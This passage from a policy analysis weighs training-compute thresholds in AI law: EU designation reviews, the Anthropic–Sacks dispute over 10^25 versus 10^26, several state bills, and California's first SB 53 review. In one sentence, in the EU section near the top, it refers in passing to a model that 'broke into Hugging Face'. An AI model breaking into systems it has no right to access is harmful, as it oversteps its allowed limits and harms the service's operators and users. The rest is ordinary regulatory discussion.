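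A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment only after six months and, if the Commission refuses, must wait at least another six to ask again. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, according to the Act's text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. The most obvious new reason is that competitors have released better models. At the forecast's growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, the largest training run would double in about six months, so some developers could make that argument in their first request.

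The European Commission has given one hint about which models it might add. It says autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designating models that run AI agents, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. These criteria would suit the kind of model that broke into Hugging Face better than any count of training operations would. But they leave developers unsure which models qualify, because autonomy comes in degrees and the Commission has published no cut-off.

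### Anthropic and Sacks

Anthropic has changed its position on the American compute threshold. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" and warned that some powerful models might not be covered, according to *Beyond FLOPs* by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. Since June 2026 it has proposed covering large developers' models from 10^25.

David Sacks, a technology investor who used to advise President Trump on AI, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for a federal safety law. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* paraphrases his argument that leading models take about 10^27 operations, so a threshold 100 times lower would cover developers of much weaker systems. Established companies would gain an advantage over these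 developers, he argued, because they could more easily afford to comply.

Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on companies that spend less on training. If compliance costs $2 million a year, it adds 20% to the training costs of a company whose only large run costs $10 million, roughly Clark's estimate for 10^25 operations. It adds only 0.2% for a company that spends $1 billion on training.

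However, Anthropic's proposal covers only large developers, and Sacks's objection, as EconoTimes reports it, doesn't address that limit. If the law used SB 53's revenue test, the first company in the example would have no extra duties until its revenue passed $500 million. The objection is stronger for mid-sized businesses, such as a software company with $600 million in revenue that trains a model well behind the frontier. It would also apply to a federal bill that adopted the 10^25 threshold without a size test.

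Nesov's outside estimate of the training compute for one of Anthropic's largest models is close to 10^27, but other Claude models advanced the frontier with less than a tenth of that. A threshold set just below the largest runs would not cover those models.

Both sides have something to gain. Anthropic's proposal would probably cover more of its own models and so raise its costs, but Anthropic can afford that, and its large competitors would face the same costs. Start-ups and their investors benefit from rules that exempt start-ups. These interests don't show which side is right, but they are a reason to check both sides' estimates of the burden.

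Yo Shavit and Joshua Achiam, who have both worked at OpenAI, differ on compute thresholds. Shavit defends them because they protect small models, while Achiam rejects compute as a standard. Their views are partly compatible, because someone who rejects compute as a test of safety could still accept it as a way to exempt small models. A law without a threshold has to cover every developer or make each one run tests to find out whether it is covered, so a count of operations can protect small developers even if it doesn't show whether a large model is safe. Their views would conflict over a law in which compute alone decided a developer's duties.

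### What a federal law would have to settle

Congress has passed no frontier safety law that would settle the number, but a federal rule with a different purpose already uses 10^25. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a Treasury Department rule, in effect since January 2025, on American investment in Chinese technology companies. It prohibits certain transactions involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and requires investors to notify the department of other transactions involving systems above 10^23. For systems trained mainly on biological sequence data, the prohibition starts at 10^24. Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold for biological models at 10^23, so the same administration used two figures a factor of ten apart within 15 months.

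The different purpose may justify the different figure, since banning an investment is a much heavier step than asking for a report. But the rule is weak support for 10^25 as a safety threshold, because federal officials could write that number into a regulation without having evidence of danger at that level.

Congress could draw several other definitions from state bills. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* points out that Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. The bill covers any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. A company that spent $150 million, including $20 million on a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, would be covered by Michigan's bill but not by California's law.

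The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed also applied to models that cost at least $5 million and were distilled from a covered model, meaning trained on its outputs. An Arizona bill, HB 4098, copied New York's combination of compute, cost and distillation. Covering distillation addresses a weakness that a lower compute threshold can't fix, but a regulator would still have to find out whose outputs a developer had trained on, and the developer might have good reason to hide it.

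Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, fears that five or ten more definitions would make compliance much harder. It wants states to share one flexible definition until there is a federal law. CSIS is less worried about differences between state laws. It sees the states as test beds that Congress should learn from, and notes that the most burdensome proposals failed while moderate ones became law. State laws have varied little so far, because most states that passed them copied California's compute threshold of 10^26.

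### How one number can be too low and too high

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who work at the law firm Cravath, say that compute thresholds will always be both over- and under-inclusive. An invented example shows why the two complaints don't cancel out. Suppose developers have released 15 dangerous models and many harmless ones:

| | Threshold at 10^25 | Threshold at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 40 | 12 |
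| Dangerous models covered | 10 | 6 |
| Harmless models covered | 30 | 6 |
| Dangerous models missed | 5 | 9 |

With the threshold at 10^25, Sacks could rightly object that the law burdens 30 harmless models, and someone worried about catastrophe that it misses five dangerous ones. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would spare 24 harmless models but miss four more dangerous ones. That is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model is less than six times as bad as burdening a harmless one.

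If a law requires a short report, almost everyone would put the ratio far above six and choose the lower threshold. More people would choose the higher one if the law required a licence and months of delay. So people who argue about the threshold without saying what the law requires above it are often arguing about different laws. They may also disagree about facts, since nobody knows how many dangerous models fall on either side of a threshold.

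Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that a compute threshold could distort research by pushing developers away from transformers towards designs that need fewer operations. They cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. The lawyers think governments that want developers to use less compute should pursue that aim openly. This is a reasonable principle, but developers already have a very strong incentive to save compute because they pay for it, and a reporting duty would add little to that incentive.

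They also worry that developers might stop training at the threshold and release models that are more biased and make more errors. This seems unlikely to do much damage, since stopping slightly early barely changes a model and stopping much earlier would hurt the developer's business.

The two lawyers want to keep clear thresholds. They reject a test with many qualitative parts as too uncertain, and ask lawmakers to choose the measure more carefully. But they don't offer a replacement for compute, and neither did Google's lobbying paper in 2023.

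### Ways to move a threshold

Since no figure stays right for long, the method of changing it matters. Lawmakers have used or considered five:

| Method | Who acts | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act (EU) | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No need to reopen the law | The Commission can put off deciding |
| State regulation (dropped from SB 53) | The attorney general | Fast | An official decides whom the law covers |
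| Yearly review (SB 53) | A state department advises, the legislature decides | Regular and public | Slow, and legislators can ignore the advice |
| Automatic adjustment | A formula | Keeps the number of models steady | Ignores better training methods |
| Second test, such as revenue | Lawmakers, in advance | Protects small developers | Misses dangerous models from small developers |

The EU has a fairly easy procedure for changing the figure but has kept it the same for three years, so the procedure is apparently not the obstacle. Changing the figure would force the Commission to choose between governments that want relief for their companies and campaigners who want stronger enforcement.

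Automatically setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would take the decision out of politics. But if Sacks's figure for leading models is right, that threshold would now be about 10^26 and would miss most of the 2026 Claude models. Models at a given level of danger would also fall below it faster than they fall below a fixed threshold. Suppose that in one year the largest run grows fourfold and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a sixth. A model that was exactly at the threshold could then be matched using a 24th of the new threshold's compute, compared with a sixth of the threshold's compute if it had stayed fixed.

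Whether a threshold should be relative to the largest models depends on the law's purpose. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a relative threshold would fit its definition well. California's law is concerned with events that kill or injure more than 50 people, and a model that can help cause one is no less dangerous after someone else trains a larger model.

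Adding a revenue test can make a lower compute threshold acceptable, because it changes which developers are covered. The Carnegie Endowment notes that most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and the revenue threshold. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would therefore mostly add models from companies that already have the staff to comply, though a start-up that exceeded it would still take on the law's few basic duties.

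### California's first review

California's Department of Technology must complete its first yearly review of SB 53 by 1 January 2027. The law's definitions should reflect "technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards", according to the review standard quoted by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators responded to opponents' objections by replacing that power with advice from the department, according to the California State Assembly.

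Orrick explained the review in 2025 as an answer to scope creep, since cheaper computing could push more and more models above the threshold. The department now also has to consider capable models that fall below it. Some of the most capable models of 2026 were below 10^26, and better training methods will probably put more there. The number of models above the threshold and the number of dangerous ones below it can both grow, so the department could find good evidence for either raising or lowering the threshold.

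*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma": lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad policies, but if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose what they know about their models' risks, so that lawmakers have better evidence for later laws. According to the report, the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years.

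If SB 53's transparency duties are meant to inform officials about AI risks, a threshold that is too high does more harm than one that is too low. A harmless model above the threshold produces some unnecessary disclosures, though even those may help officials learn which models they can safely ignore. A dangerous model below it may produce no disclosures, leaving legislators with less evidence that the threshold is wrong. This favours a lower threshold for transparency duties, but not for audits or shutdown orders, where wrongly covering a harmless model does much more harm.

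The report's contributors come from several sides of the dispute. One has since moved to Anthropic and another to California's emergency services office, and a member of the advisory group is now at OpenAI. The lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the 2025 California report that named the "trust but verify" approach, so the new report isn't an independent assessment of it. It does acknowledge that SB 53 shouldn't be the last word, and that California needs better ways to evaluate models and learn about serious incidents.

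The state has begun to build some of that capacity. Governor Newsom says his September order told agencies to speed up work under two new laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. With enough qualified evaluators, California could set a lower compute threshold, because the evaluators could examine the extra models and clear the harmless ones.

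The department's advice won't change the law by itself. If legislators act on it by passing an ordinary bill in autumn 2027, the new figure would normally take effect in January 2028, after another year of gains in algorithmic efficiency.
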